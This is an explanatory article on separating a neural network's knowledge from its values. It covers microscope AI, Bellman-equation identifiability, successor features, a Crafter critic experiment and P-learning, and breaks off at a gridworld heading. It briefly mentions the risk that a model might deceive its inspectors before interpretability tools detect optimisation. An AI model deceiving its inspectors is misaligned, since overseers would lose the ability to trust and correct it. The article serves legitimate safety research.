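# Separating What a Neural Network Knows from How It Acts and What It Values

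## What it means to read knowledge out of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input such as an image, a sentence or a board position enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the result on, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, a program scores the network's outputs against an objective and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the score. Developers therefore specify the learning process but not what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

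A network that does its job well has usually learned regularities in the world that produced its training data. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has learned something about how proteins fold, and one that beats professionals at Go has learned something about Go. Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines their internal workings. One aim of the field is to extract only a network's knowledge, without running it as an agent, that is, without letting it choose actions. This is difficult because training usually stores whatever helps the network choose good actions or estimate future reward, so facts about the world become entangled with the purpose they served.

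### Microscope AI

The best-known version of this ambition is called "microscope AI". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), lists it as the last of four ways in which Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought interpretability research could make advanced AI safer. Much of the safety community had accepted that developers would build agents. Olah proposed instead to train a predictive model on a large body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and let people (or some automated process) act on the findings. The post's example is Google Translate, which people use for its translations; a microscope version would give them an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. In the comments, Olah called the account "pretty accurate", credited Nick Cammarata with the term and said the idea owed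 much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduces the proposal to two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, using transparency tools to check that the model performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for outputs that achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions.

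Both steps have weak points. Hubinger left open whether anyone can draw a clean line between modelling and optimising. A world model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x?" probably has to run some optimisation to do so. A "pure" world model would have to exclude such questions, estimate the answers in some other way, or make them safe. Even if the line exists in theory, the available tools might detect optimisation only after the model had begun to deceive its inspectors. Hubinger also thought that better human understanding might be enough where people make a few important decisions, but not for fine motor control or large numbers of small choices. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah already agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and was betting mostly on other uses of interpretability.

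Commenters on the post disagreed about what would make a microscope safe. Steven Byrnes thought the important feature was that a microscope does not model the consequences of its own outputs, whereas any agent must. Ofer, replying to another commenter, argued that the training procedure would still have to be safe, because a microscope is also trained on some objective, such as predicting the next word, and differs from other models only in how it is used afterward.

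By 2025 the idea had lost much of its connection to this argument. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat microscope AI as a method of scientific discovery, in which researchers train a network to model a data set and then interpret the network to see which predictors it found, possibly including new ones. They argue that older techniques rely on human assumptions, usually presume linear relationships and cannot handle massive data of mixed kinds. In one of their examples, a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions revealed how defendants' faces affect rulings. In another, a network led to the discovery of previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. A more recent medical example, *Glyph* (2026), extracts concepts associated with future disease from networks trained on clinical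 data and counts a concept as interpretable if a description of it discriminates with at least 75% accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6% passed, and 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations carried over to two outside sites. The high pass rate is not very surprising, since the reports already state clinical findings in words.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Reviewing the 2019 post about a year later, Daniel Filan proposed Go as a test. Open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo had changed how people play through their moves and win estimates, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. Researchers have since had more success with chess, where they taught grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) concludes that interpretability is about the model rather than the world,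 and collects scientific cases that point both ways. Protein models yield recognisable concepts such as binding sites, but the internal circuits of models trained on single-cell data reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which gene regulates which. Networks trained on planetary orbits predict the trajectories accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics.

That objection is sound, but it concerns what the network has learned more than our ability to read it. A perfect reading of a network would recover what it learned, including errors and shortcuts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found in a model is a source of hypotheses about the model's domain, which researchers have to test with evidence from outside the model.

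The obvious shortcut with a language model is to ask it what it knows. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which the model builds a picture of what the user knows and teaches accordingly. They concede that this may sacrifice completeness and is poorly suited to potentially deceptive models. "Inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, may suit those models better. Asking also has a more basic limitation as a way to separate knowledge from behaviour, because an answer is itself behaviour and reflects whatever shaped the model's behaviour in general.

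### Agents, rewards and values

Hubinger's first step calls for a network trained only to predict, but many of the networks that people most want to read were not trained that way. Programs that play games or control robots often learn by acting and receiving rewards, and language models usually get some training of this kind after they learn to predict text. The theory of such training is called reinforcement learning, and its standard description of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process.

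*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* defines a Markov decision process as having a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is Markov if these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A world model is information that can be used to predict how the environment changes, including in response to actions, and a complete and correct one amounts to knowing P. A representation of the current state is not enough, because it might give the position of every piece on a board without containing anything about how the pieces move.

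The other terms describe the agent and its task. The reward function r assigns a number to each state the agent reaches, which determines what the agent is trained to pursue. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. The value function V(s) is the agent's average return if it starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is its average return if it starts in s, takes action a first and then follows its policy.

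These quantities obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s′) + γV(s′) ]

The E stands for an average over the possible next states s′, weighted by P(s′ | s, a). The value of an action is therefore the average reward for the next state plus the average discounted value of being there. It depends on the policy through V(s′), which is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy would choose in s′. For an agent that acts optimally, V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′) instead.

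The reward here is a function of the next state, r(s′), as in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026). Many textbooks, including *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), instead make it a function of the state and action, R(s, a). The difference matters for separating knowledge from goals. If rewards depend on where the agent lands, R(s, a) is an average over possible next states, so it contains some of P. Writing the reward as r(s′) keeps the goal in r and confines the environment's dynamics to the average over next states.

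Model-based reinforcement-learning agents estimate P and plan with it. Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly, without estimating P separately. Letcher and colleagues observe that this makes it hard to separate what a model-free agent understands about the world from what it values.

### Present, recoverable, used

A researcher who suspects that a network holds some fact, such as the location of an exit or the effect of a move, can ask three separate questions: whether the information is present, whether anyone can recover it, and whether the network uses it. Evidence about one often reveals little about the others.

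Shannon's mutual information is a standard measure of whether information is present. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, but ignores the computation needed to use that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

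For recovery, then, one has to say who is reading. Xu and colleagues fix a family F of predictors that the reader may use and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X).

The first term is the smallest average error (in log loss) that any predictor in F achieves on Y without seeing X, and the second is the smallest that any predictor in F achieves when given X. If F contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's quantity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that if F contains only linear predictors, a representation that encodes Y in a strongly non-linear way can have high total information but low usable information. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, but it cannot increase Shannon information.

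The mere presence of information in a network's activations can therefore be unremarkable. The network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more Shannon information about the current position than the input did. If a Go network receives the board as input, it is no surprise to find every stone on the board somewhere inside it. The network's contribution is to rearrange the input so that some things are easy to read off. But a single position does not normally reveal the rules by which the environment changes, so if the network contains those rules, it learned them in training and stores them in its weights.

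Recovery can also fail when the evidence fits several world models equally well, which makes the true one unidentifiable. If two environments would have produced exactly the same numbers, a reader cannot determine from them which one is real, even with unlimited computing power.

Whether a network uses a piece of information is a question about cause and effect. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that a researcher can decode from a system and information that the system's later computations use. In human vision, for instance, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. In artificial networks, researchers usually test for use with an intervention, in which they change or delete the information and check whether the later activations or the output change as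 expected. A network may also use information that a researcher's simpler tools, such as a probe (a small model trained to predict a property from activations), fail to recover, because the network's later layers process activations non-linearly.

### How knowledge and purpose mix

The entanglement itself comes in three forms, and they call for different remedies.

One obstacle is that the Bellman equation combines transition probabilities, rewards, the discount factor and the policy into a single value, and different combinations can give the same value. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which only the goal carries a reward. The best achievable value of a square then depends only on the discount factor and the length of the shortest path to the goal. Q-values show whether a step brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads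 to. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. The paper presents this as an opportunity, because an agent with limited capacity can learn a simpler model and plan just as well. But it also makes it harder to recover the environment from the agent. Better tools for inspecting the network will not remove this ambiguity, though more evidence might, such as the values the same agent assigns under other goals.

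A second form of mixing comes from what a representation keeps. A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes its input, and training favours keeping what serves the objective. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. They describe an inspector on an assembly line who must accept or reject each part. The most compressed representation that still lets the actor choose perfectly has just two states, "accept" and "reject". It doesn't include which part is on the belt or what comes after it. In trained agents with separate networks for the two roles, they found that the actor's representation tended towards information relevant to actions, and the critic's towards values and dynamics.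 If a representation has discarded something, no reader can recover it from there, so the researcher has to look in another part of the network or change the training.

Knowledge and behaviour can also share weights. In many actor-critic agents, as Garcin and colleagues describe, the actor and critic share one representation and split only at the end into two "heads", so training for both objectives adjusts the same weights. Language models take this sharing further. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats language modelling, world modelling and policy learning as forms of conditional prediction that a single network can learn without separate models. In such networks, the information may well be present and in use, and the task is to distinguish its traces in the weights from those of everything else the network has learned.

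However, knowledge and action can share weights without blending completely. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the weight changes from training a language model to predict its environment with those from training it to act. Removing the first set's most prominent output directions from the second set barely reduced performance. The two kinds of training had changed the same weight matrices largely along different directions. Researchers disagree about whether world knowledge forms a module of its own.

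### A small environment

A small environment makes these distinctions concrete. Its four states are s, x, y and G. The agent starts in s and chooses action a or b. Action a leads to x with probability 0.7 and to y with probability 0.3. Action b leads to x with probability 0.1 and to y with probability 0.9. From x or y, one step reaches G, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The rewards for arriving in x, y and G can be any numbers, and each choice of rewards defines a different task in the same environment.

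The probabilities for each action sum to one, so two numbers, 0.7 and 0.1, describe all the uncertainty in this world. An agent trained here might store both. It could also store only Q(s, a) and Q(s, b), or only which action is better, and still behave perfectly on its training task.

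## Why a value function does not reveal what the agent knows

Suppose a developer trains an agent in the four-state environment to reach G, with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for arriving in x or y. From either x or y the next step earns the reward, so V(x) = V(y) = 1. The Bellman equation then gives the two actions in s these values:

Q(s, a) = 0.7 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9

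Q(s, b) = 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9

Action a usually leads to x and action b usually leads to y, but the two actions have the same value. Since x and y are worth the same, any split of probability between them gives an action value of 0.9. Even someone who knew the rewards, the discount factor and the policy exactly couldn't recover the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 from the values. The agent's values would be the same whether or not it had learned those probabilities.

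If the developer moves the reward from G to y, the values become Q(s, a) = 0.3 and Q(s, b) = 0.9. These are the probabilities of reaching y, which a reader who knows the reward can read off. But action b has the value 0.9 in both tasks, because of the discount factor in the first and because of a probability in the second. A reader who did not know the reward could also explain the 0.9 as a 0.3 chance of earning a reward of 3. The policy adds further ambiguity, because an agent that chooses a and b equally often has V(s) = 0.6 in this task, and so does an agent that always takes some action with a 0.6 chance of reaching y.

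### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Ties like the one between x and y are common when a task has a single goal. In the single-goal maze of Letcher and colleagues, the best achievable value of a square d steps from the goal is γ^d. (If the first reward is undiscounted, as in the example above, the exponent is d − 1, but the same squares tie.) On an open grid with moves in four directions, 20 squares lie exactly five steps from the goal. With γ = 0.9, they all have a value of about 0.59.

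Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, worked out when a single value function is nevertheless enough to recover the rules. In a deterministic environment each action has only one possible next state s′, so there is no average to undo, and the Bellman equation rearranges to

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ.

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s. The reader has to know r and γ to compute the right-hand side, and then looks for the state with that value. In small simulated tasks with very precise values, this procedure found the correct next state for every state and action.

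It works only if every state has a different value and the values are accurate. If the smallest gap between two states' values is δ, Adamczyk's guarantee requires errors below δ / (2/γ + 2), which is a little under a quarter of the gap when γ = 0.9. In the maze, squares 20 and 21 steps from the goal differ by only about 0.012, so the errors would have to stay below 0.003 even if there were no ties. For continuous states, Adamczyk assumes that the difference between two states' values is at least a fixed multiple of the distance between the states, an assumption that Letcher and colleagues say rarely holds in practice. If a state has two or more continuous coordinates and values vary smoothly, ties are unavoidable, just as a hill has different points at the same height.

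When states tie in value, the calculation returns a set of candidates instead of one state. Adamczyk suggests narrowing the set with outside knowledge, such as the fact that one step can only reach nearby states. Adamczyk also suggests using value functions for other policies and tasks, since the true next state must be a candidate under each of them. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, almost any assignment of rewards to states leaves no ties. One exception is a reward for one goal and nothing else, which is a very common way to specify a task.

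Random transitions are harder to identify because each Q-value gives only one equation for a whole set of probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with four or more states, no single reward function is enough to identify the transition probabilities P, even given the Q-values for every policy and discount factor. In a simplified version of their construction, an action leads to one of three rooms, where the agent stays and collects 0, 1 or 2 at every step, depending on the room. The average reward per step is 1 whether the rooms are equally likely or have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the two environments have the same Q-values for every policy and discount factor. A reward of 1 in the middle room and 0 in the others would distinguish them, because the average would be one third in the first environment and 0.6 in the second.

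### Value equivalence

Grimm's 2020 definition of value equivalence covers all of these cases. A model, in this definition, consists of a reward function and a transition function. Each policy π has a Bellman operator T_π, which takes any function u that assigns a number to every state and returns a new function:

T_π u(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′) + γu(s′) ]

This is one step of looking ahead. The agent acts according to π, collects a reward, and uses u as its estimate of everything that comes later. Applying T_π again and again to any starting function converges to the value function of π. Now take a set Π of policies, a set U of functions, and two models with operators T and T̃. The models are value equivalent with respect to Π and U if

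T_π u = T̃_π u for every π in Π and every u in U.

In the four-state environment with the reward at G, let U contain only the value function, which has u(x) = u(y) = 1. A false model in which a always leads to x and b always leads to y is then value equivalent to the true model for every policy. Adding a function with u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1 to U rules out the false model. If Π includes both "always a" and "always b", and the reader knows that these actions lead only to x or y, only the true transition probabilities remain possible. If Π contains only "always a", the probabilities for a are still determined, but b could lead anywhere.

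Grimm shows that this pattern is general. The true model always belongs to the equivalence class, and adding policies or functions can shrink the class but never enlarge it. A function that is just a weighted sum of functions already in U changes nothing. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a class with dimension (roughly, the number of probabilities that are still free to vary) of at most

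|S| (|S||A| − mk).

A model with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free probabilities. If Π has four policies, each of which always takes a different action, every new function lowers the bound by 400, and 100 independent functions leave only the true model. If Π has just one policy, the bound never falls below 30,000, however many functions are added, because one policy is not enough to distinguish the effects of all the actions.

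This collapse to the truth requires functions that separate the states, but an agent trained on one task supplies only the value functions of that task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies models that only have to give the correct value function for each policy in Π. Many such models can remain even when Π includes every possible policy. In the four-state environment with the reward at G, V(x) = V(y) = 1 whatever the agent does, so no set of policies can separate a from b. More generally, a model can give arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that never affects any policy's value, such as the background of an image.

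A model that leaves the environment ambiguous can still support optimal planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the correct values for all policies, an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Ignoring details that don't affect values can even help. In their 2020 experiments, they compared small models trained for value equivalence with models of the same capacity trained to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models produced better policies in a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, with an especially clear advantage in the first two when capacity was tightest. A designer who wants good performance from a limited network therefore has a reason to choose a training objective that leaves the environment ambiguous. The game-playing program MuZero learns its model in roughly this way.

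### Successor representations

An agent could instead store more than one number per state. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a representation should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. He showed that an agent can learn such a representation with the same kind of updates it uses to learn values. This successor representation describes each state by how often the agent will visit every other state.

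The mathematics comes directly from the Bellman equation. Let Pπ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the policy chooses the actions:

Pπ(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

If V and r are lists with one entry per state, the Bellman equation for all states at once is V = Pπ r + γPπ V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γPπ)^(-1) Pπ r = (Pπ + γPπ² + γ²Pπ³ + …) r,

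where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in front of r holds the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. (Many texts also count the starting state as a visit, in which case the matrix is (I − γPπ)^(-1) alone.) The reward now stands apart, and a new goal needs only a new r.

For an agent that always takes action a, the row of this matrix for state s is 0.7 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.9 for G. With the reward at G, the value of s is 0.9, as before. If the developer moves the reward to y, the same row gives a value of 0.3 without further training.

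The value 0.3 is correct for always taking a, but it is a poor guide to the environment because action b would earn 0.9. The formula separates the reward from the dynamics, but those dynamics still depend on the policy. If Ψ is the matrix of discounted visits, we can undo the discounting by computing Ψ(I + γΨ)^(-1) = Pπ. But Pπ only mixes the transitions of the actions the agent takes, so if the agent never takes b, the matrix contains no information about where b leads.

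Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to environments too large for a table. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features, φ(s, a, s′)·w, where the features φ describe what happens and the weights w describe what is desirable. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of those features if the agent takes action a first and then follows π. The value is then

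Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

This version avoids the mistake in the four-state environment because the first action need not follow the policy. An agent that has tried b often enough to learn ψ(s, b) will value b at 0.9 as soon as the reward moves to y, even if its policy is to take a. The mistake returns when the reward depends on a later action, because later actions still follow the policy. If a corridor leads to s in one step, the successor features for "always a" give the corridor a value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, although the agent could earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by choosing b at s.

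Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. On a new task, the agent computes the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimates. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives in a sequence of navigation tasks and with a simulated robot arm. It lets the agent do more with its old policies, but its predictions still depend on them. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly reports that reusing successor features made learning on a new task much faster, but that a truly transferable representation would have to be independent of the old task's optimal policy.

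How much successor features retain about the environment also depends on which features are used. With one feature for every state, they amount to a separate value function for each state treated as a goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in a deterministic environment, the optimal values for all those goals determine the dynamics up to relabelling. If the only feature is the reward itself, ψ is just Q, and knowledge of the environment is no longer separated from values. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this family of methods, describes a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility, because stored predictions are accurate only for certain questions. Changes in the environment are among the harder cases. If a door closes, a model of P needs a new entry for the step through the door, whereas the stored visit counts may be wrong for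 every state from which the agent used to reach the door.

### A critic trained in the game Crafter

The methods above try to calculate the environment's rules from values. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, instead edited the input to a trained critic and recorded how its value estimate changed. They used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and has to eat, drink and sleep. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also receives 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses. The agent has no memory and observes only its surroundings and its own condition, including its inventory.

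The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, and froze the critic after 10 billion steps. They then ran 10,000 episodes and selected states to edit. For the diamond test, they took states just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each by keeping the diamond or replacing it with stone, and keeping or removing the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. They expected the version with both diamond and pickaxe to have the highest value and counted how often it did. The other tests followed the same pattern.

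| What the researchers edited | Ordering they expected | Cases | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant changed to unripe | Ripe plant higher | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water present or absent, at high and low health and thirst | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% |
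| Cow present or absent, at high and low health and hunger | Cow adds most when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 9,692 | 83.2% |
| Inventories swapped between early and late in an episode | Late inventory lowers the value in both | 10,000 | 89.1% |

These rates are far above chance. If the four values in the diamond test were in random order, only a quarter of the cases would match. Each test changes the input and holds nearly everything else fixed, so the results also show that the critic's output depends on the edited items, which a correlation alone would not show. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed an implicit world model, including the rules for when the agent can collect a diamond.

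That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The critic could produce the diamond ordering without combining the two items, by adding some value for a diamond and some for a pickaxe separately. A sharper test would be to check whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present. There is some indirect evidence that it does, since extra items in the inventory usually lower the critic's estimate. But even a critic that combines the items perfectly needs to have learned only that a reward is coming when an agent with an iron pickaxe faces a diamond. That is knowledge about the game, but it is not nearly enough to predict the next state, for instance that the diamond will move from the map to the inventory.

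Value changes can also come from the policy. The researchers repeated the tests on earlier versions of the critic and found that results could be noisy before the agent had ever collected the item being tested. The success rate on the tests rose once the agent became good at collecting the item, although the game's rules had not changed. A diamond that the agent never mines adds nothing to its expected return, so a critic could estimate that return perfectly and still fail the test.

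The inventory result mostly reflects how rewards work in Crafter. Tools and materials increase what an agent can do, yet a fuller inventory lowers the predicted value because it usually means that the agent has already collected most of the one-time rewards. Naderi and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence that the critic has learned that reward is finite. The same effect can hide the critic's knowledge of other rules. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. The researchers think that stone is so common that the inventory effect outweighs the benefit of being able to mine it. So when the critic ranks two states in the wrong order, that is not good evidence that it has failed to learn the rule being tested.

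The experimenters also supplied every concept and every ordering. They already knew that diamonds require iron pickaxes, and they checked whether the critic's values were consistent with this. This is a sensible way to audit a critic for expected knowledge, but it would not find rules that nobody had thought to test, as microscope AI was supposed to do. Some of the edits were also imperfect. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can mine the stone that replaced the diamonds. In addition, all the tests used a single trained agent.

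The study also found that the agent ended 69% of evaluation episodes by walking into lava. The rewards can explain this even if the agent had learned that lava is deadly. Lava ends an episode without a penalty, whereas starving or dying of thirst carries a penalty of 0.1 for every point of health lost, and in nearly all of these cases the agent was running low on food, water or energy. In 72% of them, the critic's estimate was negative just before the agent entered the lava, so by that estimate ending the episode was better than continuing. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava, although lava was just as deadly as before.

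## Recovering the environment's rules from value functions trained on many goals

The Crafter agent had a single reward function, but many agents learn to pursue a range of goals in the same environment, such as moving a robot hand to any of several positions. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an input and has separate values for each one. All these values depend on the same transition probabilities. Letcher and colleagues use this shared dependence in P-learning, a method for calculating a world model from an agent's values.

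P-learning takes as input the agent's Q-values and policy for each goal, the reward function that defines each goal, and the discount factor. It starts with a guess at the transition function and adjusts the guess until the Bellman equation holds for every goal. Ordinary Q-learning instead adjusts Q-values to fit the transitions that the agent observes. P-learning isn't given any transitions, so anything it gets right about them has to come from its inputs.

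### One equation per goal

For each goal g and each possible next state s′, let

M(g, s′) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

This is how much it is worth to arrive in s′ when the agent is pursuing g. The reader can calculate it from the reward function and the agent's Q-values and policy. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) M(g, s′).

For a fixed state and action, there is one such equation per goal, and the unknown probabilities are the same in all of them. Together the equations form the linear system

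MP = Q,

where M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, P lists the unknown probabilities, and Q lists the agent's values for that action under each goal.

Suppose the reader already knows that action a in the four-state environment leads to x or y. With the reward at G, arriving in either state is worth 0.9, so M has the single row (0.9, 0.9). The equation is then 0.9P(x) + 0.9P(y) = 0.9, which is just the requirement that the two probabilities sum to one.

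Now suppose the agent has also learned the goal "arrive at x, then stop", with a reward of 1 for arriving. Arriving in x is worth 1, and arriving in y is worth 0 because the next step leads to G and the agent never reaches x. The new row is therefore (1, 0). The agent's value for action a under this goal is 0.7, so the second equation gives P(x) = 0.7, and the first then gives P(y) = 0.3. For action b, whose value under this goal is 0.1, the same calculation gives P(x) = 0.1 and P(y) = 0.9.

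### Adjusting the guess

P-learning reaches such solutions by repeated correction. If the environment is small enough to list every probability in a table, the update for each state and action is

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q).

The term MP − Q holds one error per goal, the difference between the value that the current guess implies and the value the agent has learned. Multiplying by Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) shares out these errors among the next states, giving more of the correction to states that contributed more to the wrong prediction. The step size α controls how large each correction is. If it is small enough, the guess converges to

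M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀.

P₀ is the initial guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse if M has one, and otherwise gives the smallest of the solutions that minimize squared error. The first term, M⁺Q, is the part of the answer that the agent's values determine. The second term is the part of the initial guess that has no effect on any goal's value, so the updates never change it. If the columns of M are linearly independent, M⁺M equals the identity matrix I and the second term is zero.

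With only the goal G, M⁺Q is (0.5, 0.5). If the initial guess is (0.2, 0.8), the second term is (−0.3, 0.3), and the method returns the guess unchanged. It would do the same with any other pair of probabilities. A reader who saw only the final answer might mistake it for the agent's knowledge, so it helps to run the method from several initial guesses and see which parts of the answer change.

With both goals, a starting guess of (0.5, 0.5) and a step size of 0.5, the first update gives (0.6, 0.5). After 30 updates, the guess is within 0.001 of (0.7, 0.3). The intermediate guesses may not be valid probabilities, and the final guess may not be either if there are too few goals or the Q-values are too inaccurate. Letcher and colleagues suggest moving the guess to the nearest valid probabilities after each update, or using a neural network that can only output valid probabilities.

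A network is also the practical choice when there are too many states for a table. The procedure picks a goal, a state and an action at random, samples possible next states from the current model, and measures the error in the Bellman equation. If transitions are random, it draws two independent samples each time, because the gradient multiplies two averages together and using one sample for both would bias the result. In Q-learning, getting a second independent sample would require returning the environment to the same state and trying the action again. Here both samples come from the model, so drawing the second takes very little computation.

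### How many goals are enough

In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because the reader need only find the next state whose column in M matches the agent's Q-values. With several goals, two states can be confused only if they tie on every goal. Adding a small random number to each state's reward removes ties like those in the maze with probability one. A reward that fades smoothly with distance from the goal also works for almost every goal position.

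In this setting, exact recovery is still possible when the Q-values contain small errors. Let Δ be the smallest total difference, summed over the goals, between any two columns of M, and let m be the number of actions. Recovery is exact if the total error in each action's Q-values is below Δ / (2(1 + γm)). Once errors can reach Δ/2, no method can guarantee the right answer, because two different environments could have produced the same Q-values.

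Recovering random transitions usually requires at least as many goals as states, because there are as many unknown probabilities as states. One suitable set has one goal per state, which rewards the agent for reaching that state. This set can still fail for particular combinations of policy and discount factor. Letcher and colleagues construct an example with three states and three actions in which recovery fails only when the discount factor γ is 1/√2 (about 0.71). For any given environment and policies, recovery can fail at only a finite number of discount factors.

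Errors in the agent's values carry over to the estimated probabilities, and M⁺ can magnify them. Suppose the second goal in the four-state environment had the row (0.9, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). The goal would still distinguish the two states, but an error of 0.01 in the agent's value for it would change the estimate of P(x) by 0.1. The choice of goals matters as well as their number, because nearly redundant goals satisfy the theorem's conditions but give a poor estimate when the agent is imperfect.

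Fewer goals are enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states and the reader knows which ones, N − 1 goals suffice for almost all rewards, because the probabilities must sum to one, which gives the remaining equation. In the four-state environment N is 2, so the goal "arrive at x" alone would have been enough. If the reader doesn't know the possible outcomes, 2N − 1 goals suffice, because the equations must then be enough to distinguish two rival models that can disagree about as many as 2N states.

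Extra policies or discount factors can't generally replace extra goals. In the earlier example of three rooms with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the agent stays where it arrives, so the row of M is (0, 1, 2) / (1 − γ). A new discount factor multiplies the whole row by a constant, and a new policy leaves it unchanged, so neither adds an independent equation. In environments where the agent keeps moving, other discount factors or policies can add independent equations, but they don't always do so.

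The theorems also let us recover more than the successor representation does. Some agents follow a single policy but have a critic that evaluates it with each state as the goal. M is then the matrix of discounted visits, counting the starting state, and is always invertible. The visits alone give only Pπ, but the Q-values include separate values for each first action, so we can use them to find where action b leads even if the policy always takes action a. The agent must still have tried b often enough to value it accurately.

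The proofs for continuous states cover fewer cases. For deterministic environments, they use goals of the form "come within a set distance of this point, then stop", with a goal centred on every point of the state space and on points just outside it. For any two different states, some goal region contains the first but not the second. Arriving in the first state has value 1 for that goal, and arriving in the second has value at most γ because the reward is at least a step away. Two different states therefore never have the same value for every goal, but the argument needs infinitely many goals. Letcher and colleagues have not proved a result for continuous environments with random transitions when the policy depends on the goal.

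### Experiments in a gridworld

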